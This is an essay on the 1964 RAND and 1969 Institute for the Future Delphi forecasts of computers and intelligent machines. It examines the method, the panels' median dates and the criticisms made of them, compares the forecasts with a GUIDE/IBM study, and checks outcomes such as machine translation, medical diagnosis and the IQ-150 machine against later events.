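# The 1969 Institute for the Future Delphi forecast of computers and intelligent machines

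## The 1964 RAND forecast of automation and machine intelligence

In September 1969 Theodore Gordon and Robert Ament completed *Forecasts of Some Technological and Scientific Developments and Their Societal Consequences*, report R-6 of the Institute for the Future, an American research organisation. They asked experts to predict the dates of developments that Gordon had already put to a set of panels for a 1964 study. The 1969 dates are therefore easiest to understand alongside the earlier ones, and Ament later wrote a separate comparison of the two studies.

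*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described a twelve-month experiment at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. Olaf Helmer worked at RAND, and Gordon was a consultant to it. They wanted to forecast the next ten to fifty years and to test a method for doing so, since they had found almost no tested techniques for looking that far ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. The automation panel received most of the questions about computers and intelligent machines, and the science panel received a few.

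### The Delphi method and the panels

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers had been developing since the late 1940s, is a way of polling experts over several rounds without bringing them together. The organisers send a questionnaire, collect the answers, and return a summary of the group's opinions and reasons with the next questionnaire. Each expert can then keep or revise an earlier estimate, and the answers stay anonymous. Gordon and Helmer preferred this to a committee because people in a meeting may yield to a good speaker or to the majority, and may be unwilling to abandon an opinion they have given in public. They conceded that the summaries also exert social pressure, though of a milder kind.

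Of the about 150 people approached for the forecast, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. These were 35 RAND staff, 7 RAND consultants and 40 people with no connection to RAND. Fifty-one of the 82 were engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians or logicians. The participants included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel responded in each round.

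The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. These totals include volunteers from other panels, because every participant received all six sets of questions. Gordon and Helmer reported that 15% of the automation panel's participants answered all four rounds and 42% answered only one. Those percentages are consistent with a total of 26 people, four of whom answered every round. At least nine of the 19 people who answered the final questionnaire had not answered the first.

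### How a list of ideas became a set of dates

Gordon and Helmer illustrated the procedure with the science panel. In the first round, they asked panelists to name inventions and breakthroughs that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They collated the replies into 49 items, each describing one development in fixed wording for the panel to date.

In the second round, each respondent distributed 100% probability for each item across a series of time intervals, plus "later" and "never". Gordon and Helmer then worked out each respondent's 50% year, the year by which that person gave the item an even chance of having happened. They used the median of these years as the group's forecast and the quartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, as a measure of disagreement. For reliable weather forecasts, for instance, the median date was 1975 and the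 quartile range ran from 1972 to 1988.

A median of 1990 is thus the panel's middle estimate of the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, not a prediction that it will happen in 1990. Gordon and Helmer also asked the science, automation and space panels for the year by which they were 90% confident the event would have happened. For items with medians up to 2000, that year was about 1.8 times as far in the future as the 50% year. By this ratio, an item with a median of 1990 would have a 90% year of about 2011.

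For the third round, Gordon and Helmer judged that the science panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items. They announced this consensus and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. They picked 17 of the remaining 39 items to pursue further, rewrote some that respondents seemed to have read in different ways, and asked people whose dates fell outside the main group to explain them. In the fourth round, the panel saw the majority opinion on each unsettled item next to the minority's reasons, then gave dates again.

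### The IQ item

The automation panel went through the same cycle, and Gordon and Helmer used one of its items to show the effect a change of wording could have. In the second questionnaire, the item read "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". It is hard to think of an observation that would settle whether this had happened. The science panel's consensus on a nearly identical item put the event decades away, if it happened at all.

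In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel to date something quite different: the availability of a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 (the IQ item). The median date was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. The word "comprehends" was still open to argument, so in the fourth questionnaire they added a parenthesis telling respondents to interpret it behaviouristically, as the ability to respond to questions in printed English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartile range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

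Almost all of that movement was in the later forecasts. The lower quartile moved by one year and the upper quartile by twenty-five. Some respondents may have been forecasting a machine that understands what it reads, and then given earlier dates once they learned that correct answers would be enough. But other things changed along with the wording. The fourth questionnaire included a minority's argument for an early date, which was that researchers would by then have solved such problems as general pattern recognition, and four more people answered than in the previous round. Gordon and Helmer gave the item as an example of the effect they had hoped rewording would have, but admitted that they could not show a general pattern of success.

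The rewording also changed the item's subject from how machines compared with every other intelligence on the planet to a test score. A machine could reach that score and still fall far short of the original standard, so the 1990 date is weak evidence of when the panel expected computers to surpass people in general. Gordon and Helmer nonetheless included "high-IQ machines" in their sketch of the world in 2000.

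By the end, the panel agreed more closely on the IQ item than was usual for something so distant. Across the study, the quartile range was on average about as wide as the time from the study to the median, and the median fell a third of the way along it. An item 26 years off would typically have had a 26-year range, from about 1981 to 2007, but the range for the IQ item was 16 years.

### The automation panel's dates

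The final list had 25 items. Gordon and Helmer showed the dates as bars on a chart, arranged in order of median date, but printed the median as a number for only five items. The position of each remaining item sets limits on its median date, and the table below uses those limits. The universal language has a tighter limit because they counted it among the developments to expect by 2000.

| Item (wording shortened) | Median date in 1964 |
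|---|---|
| Tenfold rise in investment in computers for process control | 1974 or earlier |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 (quartiles 1970–1977) |
| Direct link from stores to banks for credit checks and records | 1974 to 1979 |
| Simple teaching machines in widespread use | 1974 to 1979 |
| Automation of office work and services, displacing 25% of the work force | 1974 to 1979 |
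| Education as a respectable leisure pastime | 1974 to 1979 |
| Sophisticated teaching machines in widespread use | 1974 to 1979 |
| Automatic libraries that find and reproduce text | 1974 to 1979 |
| Automated search for legal information | 1974 to 1979 |
| Automatic language translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1974 to 1979 |
| Automatic decision-making at management level, for industrial and national planning | 1979 (quartiles 1977–1997) |
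| Electronic prostheses, such as radar for the blind | 1979 to 1990 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979 to 1990 |
| Production-line computers with "motivation by education" | 1979 to 1990 |
| Robot services: refuse collection, household work, sewer inspection | 1979 to 1990 |
| Computers in tax collection, with access to all business records | 1979 to 1990 |
| Machine that comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (quartiles 1984–2000) |
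| Universal language arising from automated communication | 1990 to 2000 |
| Legislation by automated popular vote | 1990 to 2010 |
| Automated highways and self-steering cars | 1990 to 2010 |
| Newspapers and magazines printed in the home by remote facsimile | 1990 to 2010 |
| Man-machine symbiosis | 2010 (quartiles 1985–2600) |
| International guarantee of economic minimums, paid for by automation | 2024 (quartiles 2018–2100) |
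| Centralised wiretapping | 2024 or later |

The panel's median forecasts put both grammatical machine translation and the displacement of a quarter of the work force from offices and services within about fifteen years of the study. The panel expected robots that collect refuse and do housework before a machine that passes an IQ test, and self-steering cars after it. It therefore did not treat a high test score as a prerequisite for a useful household robot.

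The final chart of 25 dated items omits some of the experts' ideas that appeared in the second questionnaire, including personal "pocket size" high-speed computers, a permanent telephone number for each individual, and computer systems that would make most legal decisions.

In the minority comments, respondents who doubted automated diagnosis argued that some symptoms are not easily quantified. They also argued that bacteria and viruses adapt, so people would have to keep revising the judgments on which a diagnosis rested. Those who doubted automated tax collection pointed to legal difficulties and political conservatism. Respondents who gave different dates for an item may therefore have disagreed about the machine, or only about what governments would permit.

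Of the five items with printed ranges, the automation panel disagreed most about man-machine symbiosis, by which it meant extending a person's intelligence through a direct electromechanical connection between brain and computer. The middle half of its estimates ran from 1985 to 2600. The science panel's median for the same item was 2020, with a quartile range from 1990 to "never". With ranges this wide, the median is of very little use. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they had not anticipated this idea or the suggestion that people would use computers as "colleagues" rather than servants.

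The automation panel also moved towards agreement less than the others did. For every question that a panel answered more than once, Gordon and Helmer divided the final quartile range by the original one. The median ratio was 0.73 for automation, against 0.60 for science, 0.61 for weapons and 0.63 for space. A 20-year range would therefore typically shrink to about 15 years on the automation panel and 12 on the science panel. Gordon and Helmer did not explain the difference. The IQ item was an exception, as its quartile range fell from 40 years to 16 between the third and fourth questionnaires, a ratio of 0.4. This is some reason to suspect that the parenthesis helped bring the answers together, in addition to the usual effect of another round.

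### Unemployment from automation

Gordon and Helmer also asked the automation panel about people who would lose their jobs to machines. Almost all the respondents called the problem very serious. A third expected social upheavals to accompany automation. Most thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption, whether taken in advance or after the damage had begun.

The panel members proposed ten such measures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and probability of adoption. Creating new types of employment came first, rated moderately to highly effective and highly desirable. Retraining the unemployed came next, rated highly probable but only moderately effective. A 20% shorter work week, public works programmes like those of the 1930s, and a retirement age lowered by five years ranked further down, with minor to moderate expected effects. Legislation to protect household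 and service jobs from automation came last, and the panel considered it nearly useless, undesirable and improbable. The three ratings tended to rise and fall together, perhaps because respondents judged the measures they liked to be both more effective and more likely.

The majority's confidence is a little hard to reconcile with these ratings. Respondents rated no measure's effectiveness above "moderate to high", and they rated six of the ten below "moderate". Perhaps they were counting on several measures at once, but they rated each one separately.

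Gordon and Helmer were gloomier than the majority. They supposed that an automated economy would need only the ablest people to manage it, that large parts of the population might find no suitable work amid potential abundance, and that earning a living might become a privilege. They suggested that services might have to be protected from automation, the policy their panel had ranked last. One respondent rejected the premise in a comment printed in the appendix: "There is no relation between level of technology and level of employment." The respondent added that technological change was no faster than it had been over the previous hundred years.

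## The 1969 report and its dates for computers and machines

By 1969 Gordon was writing for the Institute for the Future, a new organisation in Middletown, Connecticut. Its numbered reports begin with his four-volume study of employee benefits for the chemical company DuPont. One of the volumes was a Delphi study. Helmer, Gordon's co-author on the 1964 forecast, also wrote for the institute.

The institute's publication list gives only the initials of R-6's sponsors: EPRC, CRC and WU. CRC also appears beside the institute's studies of Connecticut, and probably stands for the Connecticut Research Commission. The same three sponsors paid for a report by Richard Rochberg, Gordon and Helmer on cross-impact matrices, in which forecasters estimate how much each development, if it happened, would raise or lower the chance of every other one. Cheap household robots, for example, might make laws protecting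 service jobs more likely. The 1964 panels had dated each item separately, so their forecasts could not account for such effects.

The Institute for the Future's catalogue also tags R-6 with "cross impact matrix". This is weak evidence that Gordon and Ament used one, because the tags often don't match a report's contents. For example, the catalogue tags both a study of losses from computer systems and a study of newsprint with "immigration".

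The catalogue entry does not include the report's items, its panel or the consequences the panel expected. It also gives no 1969 median for the IQ item or any other, so it can't be used to compare the panel's dates with those from 1964. A study that IBM completed about a year later gives dates for several of the same developments, which show what another group of computer specialists expected at nearly the same time.

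### The GUIDE/IBM forecast

In *Study of Advanced Applications*, Wylie (1971) reported a Delphi study of future uses of computers. IBM sponsored it jointly with GUIDE International, an association of organisations that used IBM machines, and the respondents came from GUIDE's member companies and from IBM. They answered four questionnaires. The study began with 57 possible applications, and the respondents added 77. It followed 108 of these 134 to the end.

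For each application, respondents gave the dates by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being in use. Many of the descriptions also stated how widely the application had to be used to count. Payment by direct debit at the till, for instance, had to reach 20% of metropolitan areas, and many home services had to reach 1% of homes. The 1964 automation panel had predicted when teaching machines would be "in widespread use", so each respondent had to decide what "widespread" meant.

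The table below pairs some of the 1964 items with the closest forecasts in the GUIDE/IBM study. The wording differs in every pair.

| 1964 item | 1964 median date | Nearest GUIDE/IBM forecast | GUIDE/IBM date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic decision-making at management level | 1979 | Computers begin to assist with business and government planning, then to complete it | 1975–1980 |
| Direct link from stores to banks | 1974 to 1979 | Direct debit at the till in 20% of metropolitan areas | By 1985 |
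| Robot services, such as refuse collection and household work | 1979 to 1990 | Factory robots with many of a person's sensing and handling abilities | 1981–1985 |
| Newspapers and magazines printed in the home | 1990 to 2010 | Home printout of newspapers | 1981–1985 |
| Automated highways and self-steering cars | 1990 to 2010 | Wide-angle sensor to help cars avoid collisions | 45% of respondents said by 1985, 49% later, 6% never |
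| Legislation by automated popular vote | 1990 to 2010 | Polls and elections through terminals in 75% of homes | Dropped as of low value |

The forecasts differ most on newspapers. The 1964 median was 1990 at the earliest, five years after the end of the GUIDE/IBM period. Some of that gap may come from different standards of success, since a service should reach one home in a hundred well before most families use it. The dates for management decisions are close together. The robot forecasts are about different machines, and a factory is much more orderly than a house, so comparing them gives little evidence of whether opinion had changed.

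Wylie's description of life in 1985 is more confident than some of the panel's answers on which it was based. It includes cars equipped to avoid collisions, although fewer than half the respondents expected the sensor to be needed by then. It also includes office staff working from home through a terminal, an application the study had dropped because the panel rated its value as relatively low. The study had dropped home banking and home electronic mail for the same reason. Wylie did note that the scenarios included some of the discarded applications.

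According to the same description, the computers of 1985 would have some creativity. They would design new products to a customer's requirements, write strategic plans for companies and suggest hypotheses to scientists. The study had also considered "discovery systems", which would work with people to find the principles governing natural phenomena, but reclassified them as a capability that other applications would need. These forecasts come closer to describing machine intelligence than anything in the table. They still can't replace the IQ item, because a program could design pumps from a library of earlier designs and be unable to read a test question.

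### How much the agreement is worth

Wylie found that repeated questioning narrowed the spread of the GUIDE/IBM panel's answers for 85 of the 108 applications and left it unchanged for the other 23. The median moved for only seven, though respondents were choosing among periods of two to five years, so smaller movements would not have shown up. Even so, the stable medians slightly support the idea that the new wording of the IQ item, and not just another round of questions, brought its median forward in 1964.

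Wylie also compared the self-declared experts on each topic with the whole panel. Their medians matched in about 85% of the comparisons and were never more than one period apart. He concluded that expertise made little difference and used the whole panel's answers throughout.

The test was weak because respondents had rated their own expertise. Thirty-one rated themselves experts on home terminals and 37 on office assistance, but none were experts in either field by job title or employer. Everyone had also seen the same summaries of the group's opinion between rounds, which would tend to bring the answers of experts and non-experts closer together. These shared summaries also affect his finding that IBM's staff and its customers gave almost identical dates.

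Comparisons with other panels avoid that problem, and Wylie made two. The first was with a 1968 forecast by the firm Parsons & Williams, which had questioned participants at a seminar in Denmark on file organisation. The second was with a new Delphi study by the Institute for the Future on the risks of computer systems, for the Swedish insurer Skandia. That study had completed three rounds at the time, and Gordon wrote its final report with two co-authors in 1972. Wylie found "considerable agreement" among the studies on the applications they shared, including automated design, air traffic control and computer-assisted teaching.

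This agreement makes the GUIDE/IBM dates a somewhat better indication of opinion around Gordon's institute than they would be alone, though the Skandia study was separate from R-6. Wylie went further and took the agreement as evidence that his panel and procedure were valid, but panels that read the same trade press could agree and all be wrong.

He also checked the dates against news reports and thought pilot projects made some of them look too cautious. General Motors was already installing robots on its Vega car assembly line in 1970, while the panel's date for robots was 1981–1985. But the panel was forecasting a much more capable machine, so the Vega robots did not show that its date was too late.

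### Expected effects on society

According to its title, R-6 covers societal consequences as well as dates. The institute published a separate report by Raul de Brigard and Helmer on societal developments from 1970 to 2000, and CRC was its only listed sponsor.

The GUIDE/IBM study asked respondents to rate each application's impact on society, defined as its effect on how people live, how they see themselves and each other, and how their institutions work. It asked separately whether the application would be profitable and whether the public would find it useful. Respondents could therefore say that an application would change society a great deal without implying that it was a good idea.

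They also named events outside computing that might bring an application forward or hold it back. Banks looking for new sources of profit might speed up direct debit at the till. But banks might also fail to agree on a common system, and customers might object to losing the few days' delay before a cheque clears. Those who doubted automated tax collection in 1964 had raised similar obstacles.

The GUIDE/IBM study has little of the 1964 panel's alarm about employment. Wylie's account of 1985 includes factories that run essentially without people, but it describes their effect on workers as relief from drudgery. Computers were expected to help cure unemployment through national job banks that match people to vacancies.

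The sponsors may explain part of this. IBM sold computers, GUIDE's members had bought them, and the study was meant to find valuable new uses for them. Wylie observed that forecasts of desirable things tend to fulfil themselves, and that a Delphi study is partly a tool for shaping the future. IBM was better placed than most forecasters to use it that way.

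## What the change in dates can show

Ament compared the two forecasts in *Comparison of Delphi Forecasting Studies in 1964 and 1969*, published in *Futures* in March 1970. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, described it as a review of the 1964 forecasts "with the advantage of hindsight". That advantage was small in 1970, because 24 of the 25 automation items had median dates of 1974 or later. A comparison therefore had to depend mainly on how the experts' dates had moved.

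The dates may have moved because the experts learned something between 1964 and 1969, or because the new panel contained more optimists or understood the question differently. Gordon warned that one panel's results do not predict those of "even a different Delphi panel". It therefore helps to know how far the dates would have moved if nobody had learned anything.

### How far dates moved without new evidence

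In 1964 the science panel's median date for man-machine symbiosis was ten years later than the automation panel's, although both panels answered the same question. If the automation panel had answered five years after the science panel, readers could easily have mistaken the difference for growing optimism about connecting brains to computers.

Both panels also forecast a date for machine translation. The science panel's median fell between 1971 and 1975, and the automation panel's between 1974 and 1979. The two medians may have been almost the same or as much as eight years apart. Only the automation panel's item specified correct grammar, so the science panel may have had a cruder machine in mind.

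The dates could move much further within a single panel. The science panel's median date for the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to control personality fell from 2050 in the second questionnaire to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, a move of 67 years in about four months. During that time, Gordon and Helmer made the wording more specific, the panel's membership changed somewhat, and respondents saw each other's reasons. Gordon and Helmer guessed that the clearer wording had helped to narrow the range of answers, but were even less sure that it had moved the median.

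Gordon and Helmer had better evidence about the cause of a change in the war prevention panel's estimates. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the panel estimated the probability of a major war, and the second estimates were lower. Because the panel's membership had changed, Gordon and Helmer checked the people who had answered both times. None had raised their estimate for the next ten years, and the median reduction was 20% of the original figure. This suggests that people had changed their minds. Comparing the medians of two whole panels can't separate a change of mind from a change in membership.

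### Near and distant items

The 1964 panelists disagreed more about events they expected further in the future. An item forecast *x* years ahead typically had quartiles at about 2*x*/3 and 5*x*/3 years, a range of about *x* years. The IQ item was forecast 26 years ahead, so its 16-year range was unusually narrow.

The width of the quartile range gives a rough idea of how much the median would vary between panels. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the median is about 0.93 times the quartile range, divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For the IQ item, with 19 final respondents on the automation panel, this gives a standard error of 3.4 years.

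A comparison of two panels is subject to the errors of both. For two panels of 19 people with the same spread of opinion, the standard error of the difference between their medians is about 4.8 years, so the medians could differ by nearly ten years through chance alone. With the 26-year range typical of such a distant item, they could differ by about 15 years. For air traffic control, which had a median of 1974 and a seven-year range, they could differ by only about four years. A five-year move could therefore easily be due to chance for the IQ item, but this would be unlikely for air traffic control.

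These figures are probably too low. The respondents were not a random sample, and they had seen summaries of each other's answers. Seeing those summaries can narrow a panel's range without making another panel more likely to choose the same date.

A direct test gives a similar result. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a highly critical review of the Delphi method published by RAND, cites a 1969 study by McLoughlin in which two groups of experts independently estimated dates for the same 55 items. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. The forecaster Joseph Martino called this a "high degree of consistency". Sackman replied that this meant a margin of seven years either way, which was poor for events less than 20 years off.

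Sackman was a little harsh in applying the seven-year margin to a single panel's forecast. If both groups contributed equally to the differences, the margin for one group would be about five years. But seven years is the right margin for comparing two panels, such as those of 1964 and 1969.

Five years without a development is also stronger evidence about items expected soon than about distant ones. Suppose that in 1964 someone gave a development a 20% chance of happening by 1969 and a 50% chance by 1974. By the 1964 study's usual ratio, the 90% year would be about 1982. If the development has not happened by 1969, they should move the 50% year to about 1976, even with no other news. Hardly anyone would have expected the IQ machine by 1969, so its absence should barely have affected the date.

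When many items are considered together, chance errors on individual items tend to cancel out. But the same people date many of the items, so if most of the dates moved later, the cause could still be a panel of pessimists.

Sackman complained that researchers comparing Delphi studies rarely did this kind of arithmetic. Robert Sahr had collated three Institute for the Future studies in some 50 pages of figures, with no standard errors or correlations. Sackman also wrote that nobody had reported repeating a Delphi study later with an independent panel and the original procedure. His bibliography lists Ament's paper, so perhaps he thought the 1969 study did not follow the original closely enough to count as a repeat.

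### Vague questions

Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous. They regretted asking for specific dates for gradual developments. They also thought some vagueness was unavoidable, since precise questions can read like legal documents and put people off.

Sackman thought there was a more basic problem: the events being forecast were poorly defined. He imagined asking experts when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. An expert thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, one thinking of television the 1950s, and one thinking of two-way computer services at home the 1980s. He had the same objection to several of the 1964 automation items, including robot services and computers in tax collection. By his account, Delphi's defenders answered that questions in an objective, quantitative format give objective, quantitative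 results. This is a weak reply, because people can give an exact year for an event that nobody has defined.

Vague wording distorts the comparison less if both panels interpreted an item in the same mix of ways, because it then widens both ranges of dates without necessarily moving the medians. But interpretations can change. Someone who had used a computer terminal by 1969 might have expected more of an "automatic library" than a respondent in 1964 did, and so given a later date without being more pessimistic about computers.

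Items that combine several events are particularly hard to compare, and Gordon later advised against writing them. The 1964 tax item covered the use of computers in tax collection, access to all business records, and automatic deductions. Its date could move if people changed their minds about any one of the three.

### Changing panels and uneven expertise

Gordon and Helmer accepted some turnover in their panels but thought too much hindered agreement, so they suggested contracts to keep people from dropping out. They also thought two months between questionnaires was too long, partly because knowledge could change in the meantime. The interval between the 1964 study and the 1969 report was thirty times as long, so at least some opinions had probably changed.

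They also conceded that nobody could be equally competent in every part of a panel's subject, and that less informed answers had diluted those of the best experts. Volunteers from other panels had made this slightly worse. They preferred to fix this by having everyone answer every question and rate their own competence, but recognised that one person's "competent" might be another's "barely informed".

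Sackman doubted that expertise made much difference. For several years he had asked classes of about a dozen graduate students to put the 1964 automation and science items in the order they expected them to happen. The typical correlation between a student's order and the panel's was about 0.70, where 1 would mean an identical order. Sackman acknowledged that the exercise was informal. He had not shuffled the items, and if they followed the order of the published chart, students could see much of the panel's order in the list they were given.

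He had firmer evidence from a 1972 study by Michael Bedford at Bell Canada. Bedford put the same questions about future home communication services to 25 housewives and 26 experts, and found "remarkably few differences" between them.

Some evidence supported the defenders. Sackman cited RAND experiments in which people who rated themselves more expert were no more accurate on almanac questions, such as the population of a city. But Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that a group's rating of its own expertise was more closely related to accuracy for questions about the near future. Almanac questions may therefore understate what experts add to a forecast.

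If Sackman was right, a change of panel members matters less for the comparison, because one group of informed people should give much the same dates as another. His student exercise can't establish this because it tested only the order of the items, and two panels could agree on the order but still be ten years apart on every date.

### Group suggestion

Sackman's most serious criticism was that Delphi panels agree because respondents copy the group. He compared respondents to the people in a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a dark room, a fixed point of light appears to drift, and Sherif had people estimate how far it moved. Their estimates differed when they were alone but converged within a few sessions once they could hear each other's answers. Delphi panels usually converge in about the same number of rounds.

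He also cited a study by McGregor, who asked 246 people to predict the following year's membership of the Communist Party of the United States. The middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave them past membership figures that were five times too high, and the range narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. The true membership was about 35,000. These people had no particular reason to distrust the figures, so the study is better evidence of the effect of bad information than of group pressure. But it shows that a narrow quartile range can be far from the true value.

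Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975. In 1964, Helmer and Gordon had argued that a panel should reject an unusual opinion only if its holder failed to justify it, but they admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for justifications.

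In his later, more modest defence of Delphi, Gordon accepted that people without strong opinions might change their answers to avoid having to explain them. He thought the method was probably no more accurate than any other expert judgment, and valued it for the ideas and reasons it produced. Dalkey and Brown's experiment gives some support for taking agreement more seriously, at least in short-term forecasts. The spread of a group's answers was more closely related to the group's accuracy for predictions than for almanac questions.

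Gordon's defence doesn't help much in interpreting the change in dates, because a comparison of medians leaves out the panelists' reasons. Group suggestion is also the objection that most affects such a comparison. If it leads each panel to settle on its own date, two panels can both look confident in dates that are far apart, even when no new evidence explains the gap.

The 1964 study could also have made the two sets of dates too similar by influencing the people who answered in 1969. Gordon called it a RAND "best seller", and some of them may well have read it. If they started from the dates they remembered, the 1969 medians would have stayed closer to the old ones than their own views warranted. So a date that hardly moved is not good evidence that expert opinion had stayed the same.

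## How the forecasts turned out by 2026

If a panel is well calibrated, about half of its items should arrive after their median years, so one late item is only weak evidence of poor calibration. An item that misses its 90% year is stronger evidence, since only about one in ten should do so. The 1964 study's usual ratio gives a 90% year of 1991 for an item with a median of 1979, and about 2011 for the IQ item.

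The Institute for the Future's catalogue gives no 1969 dates, so the verdicts below use the 1964 wording and median dates. An outcome is "close" if it came within five years of the median, or of the range of years if the 1964 chart gives only a range. Some items are too vague to judge because two reasonable readings give fulfilment dates decades apart.

### Banks, data banks and legal search

The automation panel was close in expecting stores to have a direct link to banks between 1974 and 1979. In January 1974 a savings bank in Lincoln, Nebraska, put terminals in Hinky Dinky supermarkets, where shoppers could move money in and out of their accounts. Most shops had nothing similar for at least another decade, but the forecast didn't require widespread use.

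This was also true of the forecast for automated legal search, which had the same range. Lexis, a service that let lawyers search the full text of court decisions from a terminal, went on sale in 1973.

Gordon and Helmer's science panel forecast a related development, a central data store with wide access for "general or specialized information retrieval". The median forecast date fell between 1975 and 1983. The US National Library of Medicine opened MEDLINE, an online index of medical articles, in 1971. The forecast is easy to satisfy because "specialized" retrieval can cover a single subject.

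The 1964 item on automatic libraries that find and reproduce text is too vague to judge because it doesn't specify how much of a library the machine had to hold. Lexis did this for court decisions in 1973, but no comparable service covered scholarly journals until the 1990s.

The panel expected people to start printing newspapers at home between 1990 and 2010. By about 1995, anyone with a modem and a printer could do so from the first newspaper websites, though most readers soon preferred to read on screen.

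### Translation

Both 1964 panels predicted when machine translation would arrive, but only the automation panel required correct grammar. The science panel's median forecast, between 1971 and 1975, was close. In 1970 the US Air Force began using Systran, a program that produced rough English versions of Russian texts.

Correct grammar took much longer. From 1977 the Canadian government used a program called METEO to translate weather bulletins from English into French. It worked well because the bulletins had a tiny vocabulary and few sentence patterns. For ordinary text, the earliest defensible date is about 2016, at least 37 years after the automation panel's median and 25 after the latest likely 90% year. Google moved its translation service to neural networks that year, and its researchers found that the new system made about 60% fewer errors than the old one on a set of simple sentences.

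The two panels' median forecasts were at most eight years apart, but the outcomes were about 46 years apart. Either the automation panel badly underestimated the difficulty of grammar, or many of its members gave little attention to the condition.

### Medical symptoms

The panel's median forecast for the automated interpretation of medical symptoms was between 1979 and 1990. On a narrow reading, this had happened by 1972, when Tim de Dombal and colleagues at Leeds reported on a program that diagnosed the cause of acute abdominal pain from symptoms that doctors had recorded. The program was right for about 92% of 304 patients, while the most senior doctor on each case was right for 80%.

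A program that can handle almost any complaint is much more recent. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2025) compared its system MAI-DxO with practising physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis up to 85.5% of the time and the physicians about 20%. The physicians had to work without reference materials, so the gap probably overstates the system's advantage.

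The respondents who doubted this item in 1964 argued that some symptoms are hard to quantify. That was a fair objection to the Leeds program, which calculated probabilities from a fixed list of findings. It applies less to a system that works from descriptions in ordinary language, although someone still has to notice the symptom and describe it. The item's wording fits both 1972 and the 2020s, so the forecast is too vague to judge.

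### The IQ item

Programs could answer some IQ questions long before any could take a whole test. In 1964 Thomas Evans of MIT described one that solved geometric analogies, in which figure A is to figure B as figure C is to one of several choices. A person first had to encode the drawings as lists of lines and curves. *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of under 1,000 lines that scored around the human average on several published tests. It could only recognise and answer common types of question, such as number series.

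The earliest score above 150 that plausibly satisfies the item came in 2023. The Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT five of the six verbal subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard test that psychologists give to individuals. He left out the sixth, a test of short-term memory, because he considered it unsuitable for a chatbot. ChatGPT scored a verbal IQ of 155, 33 years after the panel's median year and 12 years after its 90% year.

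Roivainen's result covers only the verbal half of the test. The fourth questionnaire in 1964 described the questions as printed in English and "possibly accompanied by diagrams", and the other half of the Wechsler test depends on pictures and patterns. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) reports how several models did on tasks from a later edition. Most ranked at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension, which is equivalent to an IQ of about 131. Those that could take images ranked between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles for perceptual reasoning, equivalent to IQs between 54 and 81, so an average of the verbal and perceptual scores would be far below 150.

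In 2024 the journalist Maxim Lott worked around the problem by describing the shapes in a Mensa Norway puzzle test in words. The best model he tried, Claude 3, scored 101. This doesn't meet the clause either, because a person had looked at the diagrams for the model, which only had to reason about them. Even a model that answered every question correctly could not have met the clause, because the test reports no score above 145.

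Whether the diagrams clause is met depends on how "possibly" is read. If it makes diagrams optional, Roivainen's verbal score satisfies the item. If the machine had to handle diagrams whenever a test included them, the 2024 scores fell far short. Models have since become much better at reading pictures, but on this stricter reading the item can't have been met before 2024. Both readings put fulfilment later than the forecast date.

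The threshold of 150 is also less exact than it looks. An IQ is a person's rank among people of the same age, converted to a scale with an average of 100, and tests differ in how widely they spread the scores. About one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on the Wechsler scale, which has a standard deviation of 15. The proportion is about one in 1,100 on the Stanford-Binet scale used in 1964, with a standard deviation of 16, and about one in 54 on the Cattell scale, with 24. The item referred only to "standard IQ tests", so a machine could pass on one scale years before it passed on another.

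A person's high score is informative because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on vocabulary usually does fairly well on patterns, and someone who can answer hard questions can nearly always answer easy ones. Examiners giving the Wechsler test rely on this second tendency when they start most adults partway through many subtests and credit them with the easier questions they skipped.

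Neither assumption is safe for a machine. The models of 2024 scored near the top of the human range on tests with words and near the bottom on tests with pictures. ChatGPT scored 155 in Roivainen's test, yet when he asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it said it didn't have enough information. A model's training data may also include a published test and its answers, which makes its score harder to interpret.

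An IQ of 155 is thus much weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. The verdict is the same, because respondents were to consider only the machine's answers, according to the 1964 parenthesis. But the "high-IQ machines" in Gordon and Helmer's picture of the year 2000 are less impressive than the phrase suggests.

### Cars, robots and office jobs

The item on cars combined automated highways with vehicles that steer themselves, and its median date fell between 1990 and 2010. Engineers demonstrated an automated highway in August 1997, when cars followed magnets set into Interstate 15 near San Diego, but the US government soon abandoned the programme. In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, using cars that drove on ordinary roads with no one at the wheel. By 2025 it was selling rides in several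 large American cities. If self-steering cars make the special highway unnecessary, the forecast came true at least ten years late.

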